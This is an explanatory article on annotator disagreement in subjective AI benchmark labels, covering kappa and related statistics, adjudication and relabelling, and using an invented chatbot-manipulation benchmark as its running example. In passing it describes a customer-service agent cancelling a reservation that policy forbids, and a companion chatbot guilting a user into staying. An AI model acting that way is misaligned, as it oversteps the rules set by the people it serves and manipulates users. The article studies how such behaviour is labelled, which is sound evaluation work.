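# Low annotator agreement on subjective benchmark labels: adjudication by an auditor and the release of every annotation

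## Subjective labels and how a benchmark produces them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The quality they care about is usually abstract, such as coding ability or harmlessness, and nobody can measure it directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark articles from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, divides a benchmark into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim about the phenomenon that the score should support.

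Every item in a benchmark (one thing to judge, such as a chatbot's reply or the record of an agent's actions) needs a label that gives the right answer. A person or a program assigns the label, and the metric counts how often a model's answers match the labels. Researchers call a label they treat as correct a gold label, and they call the full set of labels used for scoring the reference. If the benchmark's builder changes a gold label, a model can gain or lose a point even though its answers stay the same.

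### Labels a program can check, and labels it cannot

Scoring is simplest when software tests decide the result. In SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, a model must write code that passes new tests for a feature without breaking what already worked. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Each score is the percentage of tasks on which the tests passed, so nobody had to interpret anything during scoring.

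Writing the tasks and the tests did require interpretation, though, and people can get that wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, about an older benchmark of the same kind, describes task statements that allowed several valid readings while the tests accepted only one. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and wrote in February 2026 that flawed tests rejected working code in at least 59.4% of them. A checkable label is one that comes out the same whoever runs the check, but it may still be the wrong label.

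Other labels require a person's judgment. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) contrasts "Does this image contain a bird?", on which nearly everyone agrees, with "Is this comment toxic?", on which people often disagree.

Both kinds of label can apply to the same material. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies a customer-service benchmark in which an agent, a language model that can call tools, handles airline and retail requests under a written policy. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel, and the agent cancels it. A program that compares the final database with the correct one fails this episode every time. Policy compliance is harder to judge. Two annotators (people who assign labels by following written guidelines) read the same policy document, labelled 120 episodes independently,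 and agreed on compliance in 65% of them. They agreed in 84% on whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly. Afterwards they had to settle, among other points, whether an agent has complied if it breaks a rule but repairs the damage before the conversation ends.

Annotators have similar trouble with manipulation. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a study of manipulation in conversations, five college students judged whether each dialogue contained any. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognise but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. That is unsurprising, since an honest denial can use the same words as a manipulative one. Annotators for *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation by chatbots, used the scoring scale differently, even within the same annotator group. Some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120.

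A single word can make a post's emotion hard to label. Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 Arabic posts containing *qalaq* ("anxiety" or "worry") for *Beyond the Keyword*. People use the word to describe their own distress, but also in diplomatic statements of grave concern and remarks about worrying market figures. Two native speakers sorted the posts into six categories and chose the same category for 51.1% of them.

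The topic alone does not determine whether a label is subjective. Annotators checking chatbot conversations for *MEDAL* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, agreed more than 95% of the time on whether a reply was unsafe, and less often (though still above 74%) on whether it was repetitive. Raw agreement is high when a problem is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will almost always agree. Even so, safety labels evidently need not be contentious. Much depends on which items are in the set. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in eight countries whose respondents differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, while respondents everywhere rated support for mass murder as very harmful. The wording of the question also matters, because a text can be clear under one set of labels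 and ambiguous under another.

### A hundred chatbot replies

An invented case makes the mechanics easier to follow. Suppose a company builds a benchmark from 100 replies by a companion chatbot. Two annotators, A and B, read each reply and mark it "manipulative" or "not manipulative", without seeing each other's answers. Their labels come out like this:

| | B: manipulative | B: not manipulative | Total |
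|---|---|---|---|
| **A: manipulative** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **A: not manipulative** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Annotators A and B agree on 70 replies and disagree on 30. One of the 30 is the chatbot's answer to a user who has said good night: "Already? I was just starting to enjoy this evening." Both annotators read it carefully, but A sees an attempt to make the user feel guilty for leaving and B sees small talk.

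### From guidelines to one label per item

Turning 200 judgements into a published answer key of 100 usually starts with drafting the guidelines, the written definitions and rules that annotators apply. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) advises including an "I don't know" label, so that annotators do not have to force a doubtful text into a category. The invented benchmark has no such label, so its design excludes doubt before anyone has read a reply. It also excludes degree, because a faint nudge and a threat both have to be labelled "manipulative". Rules can override a reader's interpretation too. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) gives the example of a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the nation's capital. One project's guidelines required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so the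 correct label placed her in the city she had left.

Annotators then do a first round of labelling independently, before any discussion. Boudoua and colleagues suggest that at least two experts blindly label a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 documents. This round records each person's choice, but usually not the reasons for it unless the form asks for them. It also doesn't show how a third or a tenth reader would have chosen, and those missing labels can matter a lot. When Aroyo and Welty had crowdworkers mark medical relations in sentences, the overall pattern of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence.

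The builder then measures agreement, often with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches two annotators would produce by chance. This single number doesn't show that A marks more replies as manipulative than B does, or that 20 of the 30 splits in the table above run in the same direction. Ibrahim and colleagues broke their figure down by category and found that one annotator had used the label for sociopolitical anxiety 120 times and the other 229 times. With numerical scores, the loss of this information can be deliberate. *CogManip* rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them with an AI judge's. This removes idiosyncratic scoring habits, along with any real difference in how much manipulation each person saw.

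If agreement is poor, the annotators discuss their disagreements, the builder revises the guidelines, and the annotators do another round. Boudoua and colleagues find that two rounds are usually enough. Others repeat this process on successive batches of the data, as Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) recommend in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. By the second round, each annotator has heard the other's case, so the labels no longer record first impressions. The new rule may also give one label to cases that the old rule distinguished. Im's annotators decided to judge compliance by the state of affairs at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke the policy and then fixed the problem received the same label as an agent that never broke it. That rule is defensible for a company that cares about outcomes, but poor for anyone who wants to know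 how often agents break the policy. Those users can return to the first-round labels only if the builder keeps them, as Im did.

Adjudication, meaning any procedure that turns conflicting labels into one, resolves the disagreements that remain after the revisions. The *SELF-PERCEPT* researchers used the majority label from their five students. When only two annotators label an item and they disagree, there is no majority, so either a third party, here called the auditor, reviews the item and sets the final label, or the annotators discuss it until they agree. The final label may differ from both of the original ones. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed all 489 posts on which their two annotators had disagreed and gave 80 of them a category that neither had picked. They also changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the two had agreed. They published how each post's final label relates to the original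 pair, but they had recorded no reasons for the 489 decisions, so readers cannot find out why those labels were chosen.

Finally, the builder publishes one label per item. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in research plans, a senior annotator's rulings replaced the earlier labels and became the gold labels. Other teams keep more than the final label. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment during Bangladesh's July uprising, has a log for each disputed label with the two initial labels, the annotators' confidence and the senior validator's decision. Such logs are part of what may be called the annotation record: every label from every round, the auditor's decisions, and the versions of the guidelines.

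Many published datasets come without a clear account of how annotations were adjudicated. Klie and colleagues examined papers that introduced text datasets. Where adjudication applied, 34% reported majority voting, 14% reported manual curation, and 46% did not report the method clearly or at all. The sample came from leading conferences, so ordinary practice is probably worse.

The published file of the invented benchmark has 100 rows, each with one verdict. If the auditor sided with A on the good-night reply, its row shows the same verdict as the row for a reply that both annotators immediately condemned.

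### Two aims, and two meanings of a split

Whether this loss matters depends on what the builder wanted the labels for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two aims. In prescriptive labelling, annotators set their own opinions aside and apply the one standard set out in the guidelines. A social media company needs this if it wants a model that enforces its content policy. Descriptive labelling records what people think, as a survey does, and suits a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ.

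How to treat the 30 split replies depends on what the company wants from the labels. If it has adopted a rule that any reply that makes the user feel guilty for leaving counts as manipulative, a split on the good-night reply is a fault. Either an annotator misapplied the rule or the rule fails to specify what counts as making someone feel guilty, so someone should retrain the annotator or fix the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues accordingly treat disagreement under this aim as "a call to action". If the company instead wants to know how users take such replies, the split shows that some readers feel pressured and others do not, and an auditor who "resolves" it deletes that result. Annotators still make mistakes under this descriptive aim, but the mistakes are harder to catch because there is no agreed standard to check a label against.

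Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions alone can change annotator agreement. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions, and a second applied detailed guidelines. The control group received the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

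| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (chance-corrected, for several annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The posts were identical and the assignment was random, so the jump to 0.78 was due to the guidelines. The second group had learned to apply a rule, which does not show that the posts already had correct labels that the other 40 people missed. Aroyo and Welty scorn such gains. In their experience, more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving the data, "perfuming the agreement scores". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. For a company enforcing a policy, consistency is a large part of quality. Aroyo and Welty wanted to know what a sentence conveys to its readers, and a rule that stops readers from reporting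 this does harm.

The control group's result should worry benchmark builders more. A short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions outright, and the posts that divided annotators did not differ systematically between the two groups. A benchmark that defines manipulation in a line or two, collects two labels per reply and has an auditor resolve disagreements has therefore probably gathered opinions and published them as a standard. Röttger and colleagues call such mixed data an undesirable middle ground, with no clear use. The builder can't easily recast the data as descriptive afterwards, because a fair picture of opinion on each item takes dozens of annotators, perhaps hundreds, from a defined population, and the benchmark has only two, A and B. Prescriptive labelling is also limited, because even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

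### From noise to information

For a long time researchers treated disagreement mainly as noise. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace many of today's methods for combining labels to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which assumes one hidden true label per item and attributes every departure from it to the annotators' unreliability. Aroyo and Welty challenged that assumption in 2015, arguing that disagreement is a signal that can reveal a vague sentence or a badly drawn category as well as a careless worker. Plank's 2022 paper proposed the term human label variation for differences that reflect more than one plausible reading, partly because "disagreement" suggests that somebody must be wrong. By then, the practice of keeping and using differing judgements instead of reducing them to one label was known as perspectivism. It also has a workshop series, and the preface to NLPerspectives'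 *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2025) lists three rounds, in 2021, 2023 and 2025, of a shared competition in learning from data on which annotators disagree. After reviewing 346 papers, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, describe "ground truth" itself as something people manufacture through a series of choices, many of them invisible. Some differences between annotators are still just slips of attention, and Plank lists telling those apart from real variation among the open problems.

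## What a low kappa after the first round shows

Annotators A and B agreed on 70 of the 100 chatbot replies, but two people who labelled at random would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

### Calculating kappa

The calculation starts from how often each annotator uses each label. A marked 40% of the replies as manipulative and B marked 30%. If both kept to those rates but ignored the replies, they would both choose "manipulative" for 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of them, and both choose "not manipulative" for 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.54. Then:

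kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and B, kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The top of the fraction is their agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved, so they reached about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected from random labelling, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

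Statisticians estimate chance agreement with a model of how people would label if they paid no attention to the items, and they disagree about which model to use. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare three coefficients on a table with the same four counts as A and B's. Cohen's kappa gives each annotator a separate labelling rate. Scott's pi gives both the same rate, here the average of 35%, and comes out at 0.34. An older coefficient, S, treats every label as equally likely and comes out at 0.40. A builder can raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. If A and B's form had offered eight more labels, all unused, S would have been 0.67 with the same 70% agreement.

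### When one label dominates

The choice of model matters much more when most items have the same label, as they often do when a benchmark concerns a rare fault. Suppose the company collects two more sets of 100 replies, and A and B agree on 80 in each:

| | Both "manipulative" | Only A | Only B | Both "not manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced set** | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| **Skewed set** | 2 | 10 | 10 | 78 |

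A and B agree on 80% of the replies in both sets. In the balanced set, both annotators use each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. In the skewed set, both mark 88% of the replies as "not manipulative", so chance agreement rises to 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79, and kappa falls to about 0.05.

This is the prevalence problem. At the same raw agreement, kappa falls as one label becomes more common. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec and colleagues, 2017) plotted kappa against prevalence and found the effect noticeable above about 60%. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for testing AI systems that answer from retrieved documents, explains that when one label is very common, kappa depends almost entirely on the few items with the rarer label. The skewed set had 22 replies that at least one annotator marked as manipulative, and the annotators agreed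 on only two of them.

Two other statistics avoid the drop. One is PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), which fixes chance agreement at 0.50 for a two-label task, however often the annotators use each label. It stays at 0.60 in both sets. But *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out that PABAK depends only on observed agreement. With two labels, it is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 80% figure.

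For AC1, the statistician Kilem Gwet supposed that annotators are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the rest. They can then agree by chance only on items where at least one of them flipped a coin, and they do so half the time. Nobody can see which items those were, so Gwet estimated their share from the balance of the labels, taking a more even split as a sign of more guessing. For the skewed set, the estimated share is 4 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 42%. Chance agreement is half of that, 0.21, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.75.

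| Statistic | Model of chance | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator labels at random, at a personal rate | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Scott's pi | Both label at random, at one shared rate | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| PABAK | Both labels are equally likely | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Annotators flip a coin, but only on some items | 0.60 | 0.75 |

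Supporters of AC1 argue that a reliability figure should be consistent with raw agreement. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, studied four pairs of raters who agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. For the three pairs that disagreed on any case, kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 and AC1 from 0.76 to 0.84. Gwet, a co-author, holds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas under kappa it can approach 1. AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa in simulations cited by Menzner and Leidner (2026) in *Multi-Label Agreement*.

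Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1 responds to prevalence in the wrong direction. Its chance term is the rate at which two independent annotators with the same labelling rate would *disagree*, so at a fixed level of agreement AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided. In their example, both annotators rate 90% of the items positive and agree on 80%. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because they never rate the same item negative. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. AC1 has the same problem on the skewed set of replies. If A and B had labelled it at random at their 88% rate, AC1 would have been about 0.73, barely below their actual 0.75.

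For a benchmark of manipulation, kappa therefore gives the better warning. But it depends on the mix of replies as well as the annotators' skill, so a low kappa doesn't by itself show that the annotators are poor. Suppose that each annotator labels 90% of both manipulative and non-manipulative replies correctly, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators will then agree on 82% of any set, but kappa will be 0.64 if half the replies are manipulative and 0.25 if 5% are. The labels in the second set are also less reliable, even though the annotators are equally skilled, because only about a third of the replies that an annotator marks as manipulative really are. A low kappa after the first round describes these labels on these items, and a builder shouldn't compare it with a kappa from a set with a very different mix.

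There are also tasks where agreement on the common label deserves full credit. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers working through a checklist of possible defects, most of which should remain unticked. Confirming that a defect is absent is part of their job. Whether the same holds for a benchmark depends on how much a correct "no" matters and whether the annotators considered each item before answering.

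### The same effect in published benchmarks

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that trade Chinese shares in simulated accounts. Two annotators with backgrounds in finance judged, among other things, whether an agent's later trade in a stock followed coherently from its earlier one. They chose the same label for 1,221 of 1,293 pairs of trades (94.4%). Because both labelled nearly everything "coherent", chance agreement was 0.891 and kappa was only 0.49. AC1 was about 0.94, but random labelling at the annotators' own rates would have given roughly 0.89.

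The low kappa reflected a real difference in how the two annotators labelled pairs. One used "partially coherent" 15 times and the other 77 times, and they agreed on only 10 of those pairs. The benchmark counts anything short of "coherent" as a gap in the agent's reasoning, and also counts cases the annotators could not determine. Qwen3 235B had gaps in 7.5% of its trade pairs by one annotator's labels and in 25% by the other's. A reader who saw only the 94.4% would not expect such a difference. After the two annotators and two outside experts reviewed the disputed pairs, 70 pairs were labelled "partially coherent", close to the second annotator's 77.

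A kappa near zero may also mean that the items gave the annotators almost nothing to distinguish. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked which kinds of information appear in the reports behind SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI has stopped using. The final labels cover 441 bug reports:

| Information in the report | Share of reports | Raw agreement | Kappa |
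|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the bug | 100% | 96.6% | −0.02 |
| Environment (operating system, versions) | 48.1% | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| Suggested fix, written as code | 8.6% | 96.1% | 0.76 |
| Affected file | 5.0% | 93.4% | 0.19 |

Every report has a summary in the final labels, so we cannot tell from these reports whether the annotators would notice a missing one. We would expect a kappa just below zero if each annotator missed a few summaries but no two missed the same one. Bruno and colleagues left the summary label out of their statistical analysis because a feature that every report has cannot explain why an agent repairs some bugs and not others.

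A rare label makes kappa sensitive to a handful of disagreements, but it doesn't force kappa down. Only 8.6% of the reports contain a suggested fix written as code, yet kappa for that label is 0.76 because the annotators mostly found the same ones. Prevalence alone, a common excuse for low kappa, therefore doesn't fully explain the kappa of 0.19 for the affected file.

In the extreme case, one annotator gives every item the same label. Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero however often the other annotator agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks AI harms through social media comments, reports such zeros and takes the high AC1 values beside them as evidence of strong reliability. That interpretation is too generous, because an annotator who never used the rarer label has not shown that they can recognise it. If both annotators give every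 item the same label, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, as Liu and colleagues found with 87 trade pairs from a newer model.

### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who label all the same items with unordered categories. Other designs need other coefficients.

Fleiss' kappa can be used with more than two annotators. Each item's score is the share of annotator pairs that agree on its label. If four of five annotators call a reply manipulative, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the item scores 0.6. The coefficient averages these scores and corrects for chance using the label frequencies pooled across all annotators. Artstein and Poesio point out that, because of this pooling, it generalises Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa, despite its name. It also requires the same number of labels on every item.

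Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing, for example because each crowdworker sees only part of a dataset. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Because the formula uses disagreement, researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha also suits numerical ratings and items with several labels at once. This choice makes alphas harder to compare, because a different distance measure can give a different value for the same labels.

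Weighted kappa is meant for ordered scales, on which some disagreements are worse than others. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed the diagnoses that two neurologists gave 149 patients in Winnipeg, on a four-step scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed exactly on 64 patients and were one step apart on another 64. Ordinary kappa gives no credit for a one-step difference and comes to 0.21. With two-thirds credit for a one-step difference and one-third for a two-step difference, weighted kappa is 0.38. Weighted kappa would also suit a benchmark that rates manipulation from 0 to 4, although somebody has to decide how much credit to give for a near miss.

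### How precise the number is

A kappa from 100 items is an estimate, and another 100 replies from the same chatbot would give a different one. A rough standard error is the square root of (observed agreement × disagreement / number of items), divided by (1 − chance agreement). For the balanced set this is 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the kappa of 0.60 has an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.76. The kappa of 0.35 from the original 100 replies has an interval of about 0.15 to 0.54. Halving the width of these intervals takes four times as many items.

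The rough formula is less reliable when one label dominates. A fuller version, which also lets the label frequencies vary between samples, gives a range for kappa of about −0.17 to 0.27 for the skewed set. Those 100 replies are not enough to tell whether the annotators are guessing or agree a little.

Kappa is uncertain even when agreement is strong. In an example from the R Project for Statistical Computing, two people sorted 100 cases into three categories and agreed on 89, giving a kappa of 0.80 with an interval from 0.68 to 0.91. All these intervals account only for chance in the sampling of items, not for the choice of annotators. A pair other than A and B might disagree more, or about other replies.

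### Where the cut-offs came from

Many papers describe kappa in words, using a scale from Landis and Koch. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". A cut-off of 0.6 therefore separates "moderate" from "substantial". Landis and Koch offered these bands as consistent wording for their multiple sclerosis example and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They did not derive them from any study of how well labels perform.

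Applying the bands to other statistics causes further confusion. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models locate what a text describes in a video, reports AC1 values from 0.782 to 0.947 and describes them as substantial to near-perfect on Landis and Koch's scale. Vach and Gerke reject that practice because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often much higher. The benchmark's lowest AC1 comes from surgery videos, where raw agreement was 83%. If the annotators were choosing between two labels, those figures correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, which is slight or fair on the same scale.

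The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.8 have a different origin. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces them to Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in social research. Krippendorff had observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. His observation concerned alpha and assumed that the disagreement was random. In 1996, Carletta helped extend the rule to kappa and to language processing.

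Reidsma and Carletta then tested whether a kappa of 0.8 makes labels safe for training classifiers. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, added errors to imitate human annotators, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network did better against the true labels than against the annotators' labels, even at low kappa. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to do the same, and its measured accuracy could exceed its real accuracy. If the features predicted the labels only weakly, this happened even at a kappa above 0.8. Benchmarks often test models that have not trained on their labels, so the effect may differ in size there. The finding still undermines the cut-off, because the same kappa can result from harmless random errors or from misleading systematic ones.

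The choice of formula can decide whether a dataset passes. Artstein and Poesio describe a finding by Barbara Di Eugenio and Michael Glass that, for the same data, kappa computed from each annotator's own label frequencies and kappa computed from pooled frequencies can fall on opposite sides of 0.67. Sampling error can also decide the result, as the interval around 0.60 shows. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, reports proposals to judge agreement on subjective tasks against the level reached when the same study is repeated, instead of against a universal cut-off. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, says that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. For example, labels too noisy to rank two similar chatbots may be good enough to identify one that constantly manipulates people.

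### What kappa cannot show

A low kappa shows that two people applying the same guidelines to the same items did not agree much more often than their labelling rates would predict, but it does not show why. If all 20 disagreements in the balanced set run in one direction, with A choosing "manipulative" and B "not manipulative" each time, A marks 60 replies as manipulative and B marks 40. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement drops to 0.48 and kappa rises slightly, to 0.62. Splits in both directions may come from lapses of attention or from replies that are hard to read, while a one-sided pattern suggests that A has a lower threshold for manipulation than B. The two patterns call for different responses, but kappa hardly distinguishes them and is slightly higher for the one-sided pattern. It also would not reveal a specific dispute about the rules, such as the one Im's annotators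 had over agents that broke a policy and then repaired the damage.

High agreement does not prove that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Suppose the company told its annotators to mark a reply as manipulative whenever it contains a question. A and B would agree almost perfectly, but they would miss threats that contain no question and mark ordinary polite questions as manipulative. Artstein and Poesio compare such annotators to two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong. James adds less obvious causes of misleading agreement, including tight deadlines that encourage superficial judgements and groups of experts who share the same blind spots.

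Artstein and Poesio regard reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity. They argue that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not fit the data. This reasoning suits prescriptive labels better than descriptive ones, because annotators can disagree on a descriptive label without any of them being wrong.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of label pairs, which shows how many items each annotator put in each category and how often each combination occurred. Readers can use it to calculate any of these coefficients for two annotators and to spot one-sided disagreements. The counts should come from the first round, because agreement measured after discussion or adjudication partly reflects those procedures. Raw agreement, kappa and a confidence interval should appear beside the table. Menzner and Leidner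 also advise researchers to choose their main coefficient in advance and report at least one alternative, so that they can't pick whichever gives the most flattering result.

Agreement figures for each label category matter because an overall coefficient can hide which category is in dispute. Artstein, in a later chapter on agreement, recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data and not just to accept or reject a labelling scheme. In Liu and colleagues' trading labels, the annotators agreed on which pairs could not be determined, which lifts the overall kappa to 0.49. Their counts give a kappa of only 0.20 for "partially coherent" against all other labels.

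With two labels, kappa is the same whichever of them one singles out, so a builder needs another figure for each label. One option is to take all the uses of a label by either annotator and report the share that the other annotator matched. For the original 100 replies, the complete entry would read:

| First-round result | A and B, 100 replies |
|---|---|
| Both "manipulative" | 20 |
| Only A "manipulative" | 20 |
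| Only B "manipulative" | 10 |
| Both "not manipulative" | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa (95% interval) | 0.35 (about 0.15 to 0.54) |
| Matched uses of "manipulative" | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Matched uses of "not manipulative" | 100 of 130 (77%) |

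## Finding the cause of disagreement and labelling again

The company could send the 30 chatbot replies on which A and B disagreed straight to an auditor, or ask A and B to label them again. Relabelling is useful only if the company first deals with the cause of the disagreement, and there are at least four possible causes.

### Four causes

The simplest cause is a slip. B meant to mark a threatening reply as manipulative but clicked the wrong button, or skimmed it after reading 80 others without a break. When B sees the reply again, B picks the other label and says the first was a mistake. The builder should correct the label and look at the working conditions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) suggests shorter sessions, breaks, a random order of items and a check for suspiciously fast answers. New guidelines would not help, because B already knew the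 rule.

When a guideline is unclear, both annotators stand by their labels but cite different rules. For example, A may count any reply that makes the user feel guilty, while B counts only replies that seem designed to. These disputes tend to cluster, so a builder who sorts the 30 splits by subject may find that ten are about saying goodbye. The builder can fix this by choosing one rule, writing it down with an example, and relabelling every reply it affects, including those on which A and B agreed, since they may have agreed for different reasons.

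Sometimes annotators disagree because the item gives too little context. The chatbot's good-night reply may be harmless the first time, but not after the user has said three times that they need to sleep. An annotator who sees only the last exchange has to guess. If the labels change once annotators see the whole conversation, missing context was the cause, and the builder should show more context or drop the item. Before labelling began, Im found that the software that prepared the agent episodes had cut off some of the information the agents received from their tools. The annotators would have judged the agents without it, so Im fixed the software and regenerated all the files.

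The last cause is a real difference of judgement. A and B understand the rule in the same way and have read the same conversation, but they still disagree about whether the chatbot put pressure on the user, though each can follow the other's reasoning. Labelling again will not settle this. If the benchmark's labels are meant to apply a policy, someone with authority over the policy has to decide. If they are meant to record how people perceive such replies, the builder should keep both labels and recruit more annotators.

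A builder can recognise a real difference only by ruling out the other three causes, so anyone who skips those checks will attribute too many disagreements to real differences. Disagreement about a single reply can also have several causes at once.

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to find slips is to give annotators the same items again after they have had time to forget their answers. Researchers rarely do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

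They propose a grid that combines this self-agreement with ordinary agreement between annotators. In this grid, an item counts as subjective if annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own labels. If they disagree with each other and with themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling was poor. If they agree with each other and with themselves, the item is straightforward. It should be rare for annotators to agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels. This could come from a systematic error, or from a change in public attitudes between the two rounds.

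To try out the grid, Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had often disagreed. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled all 200 items twice, two weeks apart.

| Task | Two people agree | Same person agrees after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
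| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Two people disagreed on 33.3% of items, and one person changed their own answer on 25.8%. If every annotator had the same chance of choosing each label on a given item, these two rates would be equal, so the gap between them reflects stable differences between people. More than three-quarters of the disagreement would therefore have occurred even among annotators with no such differences. The true share may be higher, because anyone who remembered their first answer would look more consistent than they were.

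The gap between the columns is largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually treat as objective. It is much smaller for offensive language, which they usually treat as subjective. Fifty items per task is too few to rank the tasks with confidence, but builders evidently shouldn't assume from the topic alone that annotators disagree because they hold different opinions.

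The grid did less well at identifying causes. Two postdoctoral researchers read the items and classed each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classes weren't significantly related to the agreement figures, and the two researchers agreed little with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks. The grid may not separate the causes, or people may not be able to recognise them by reading the item. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that their test failed to validate the idea. Repeat labelling still measures how stable the labels are. To find out whether a changed label was a slip or a close call, the builder has to show the annotator both answers and ask.

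In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). The researchers then picked 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 texts with small or moderate differences for comparison. Two of the annotators rated these 250 texts again four months later. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68, while no pair of annotators had a correlation above 0.24 on the same texts in the first round.

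Most of that rise is probably regression to the mean. A large disagreement is often partly an accident, such as a hasty score or a distracting previous text, and the same accident seldom happens twice. If researchers select the texts with the worst disagreements and have them scored again, agreement will improve even if nobody has learned anything. The new correlation was close to the 0.63 that the same two annotators had reached across all 1,000 texts. Their second scores also correlated more strongly with each other than with each annotator's own first scores (0.58 and 0.42).

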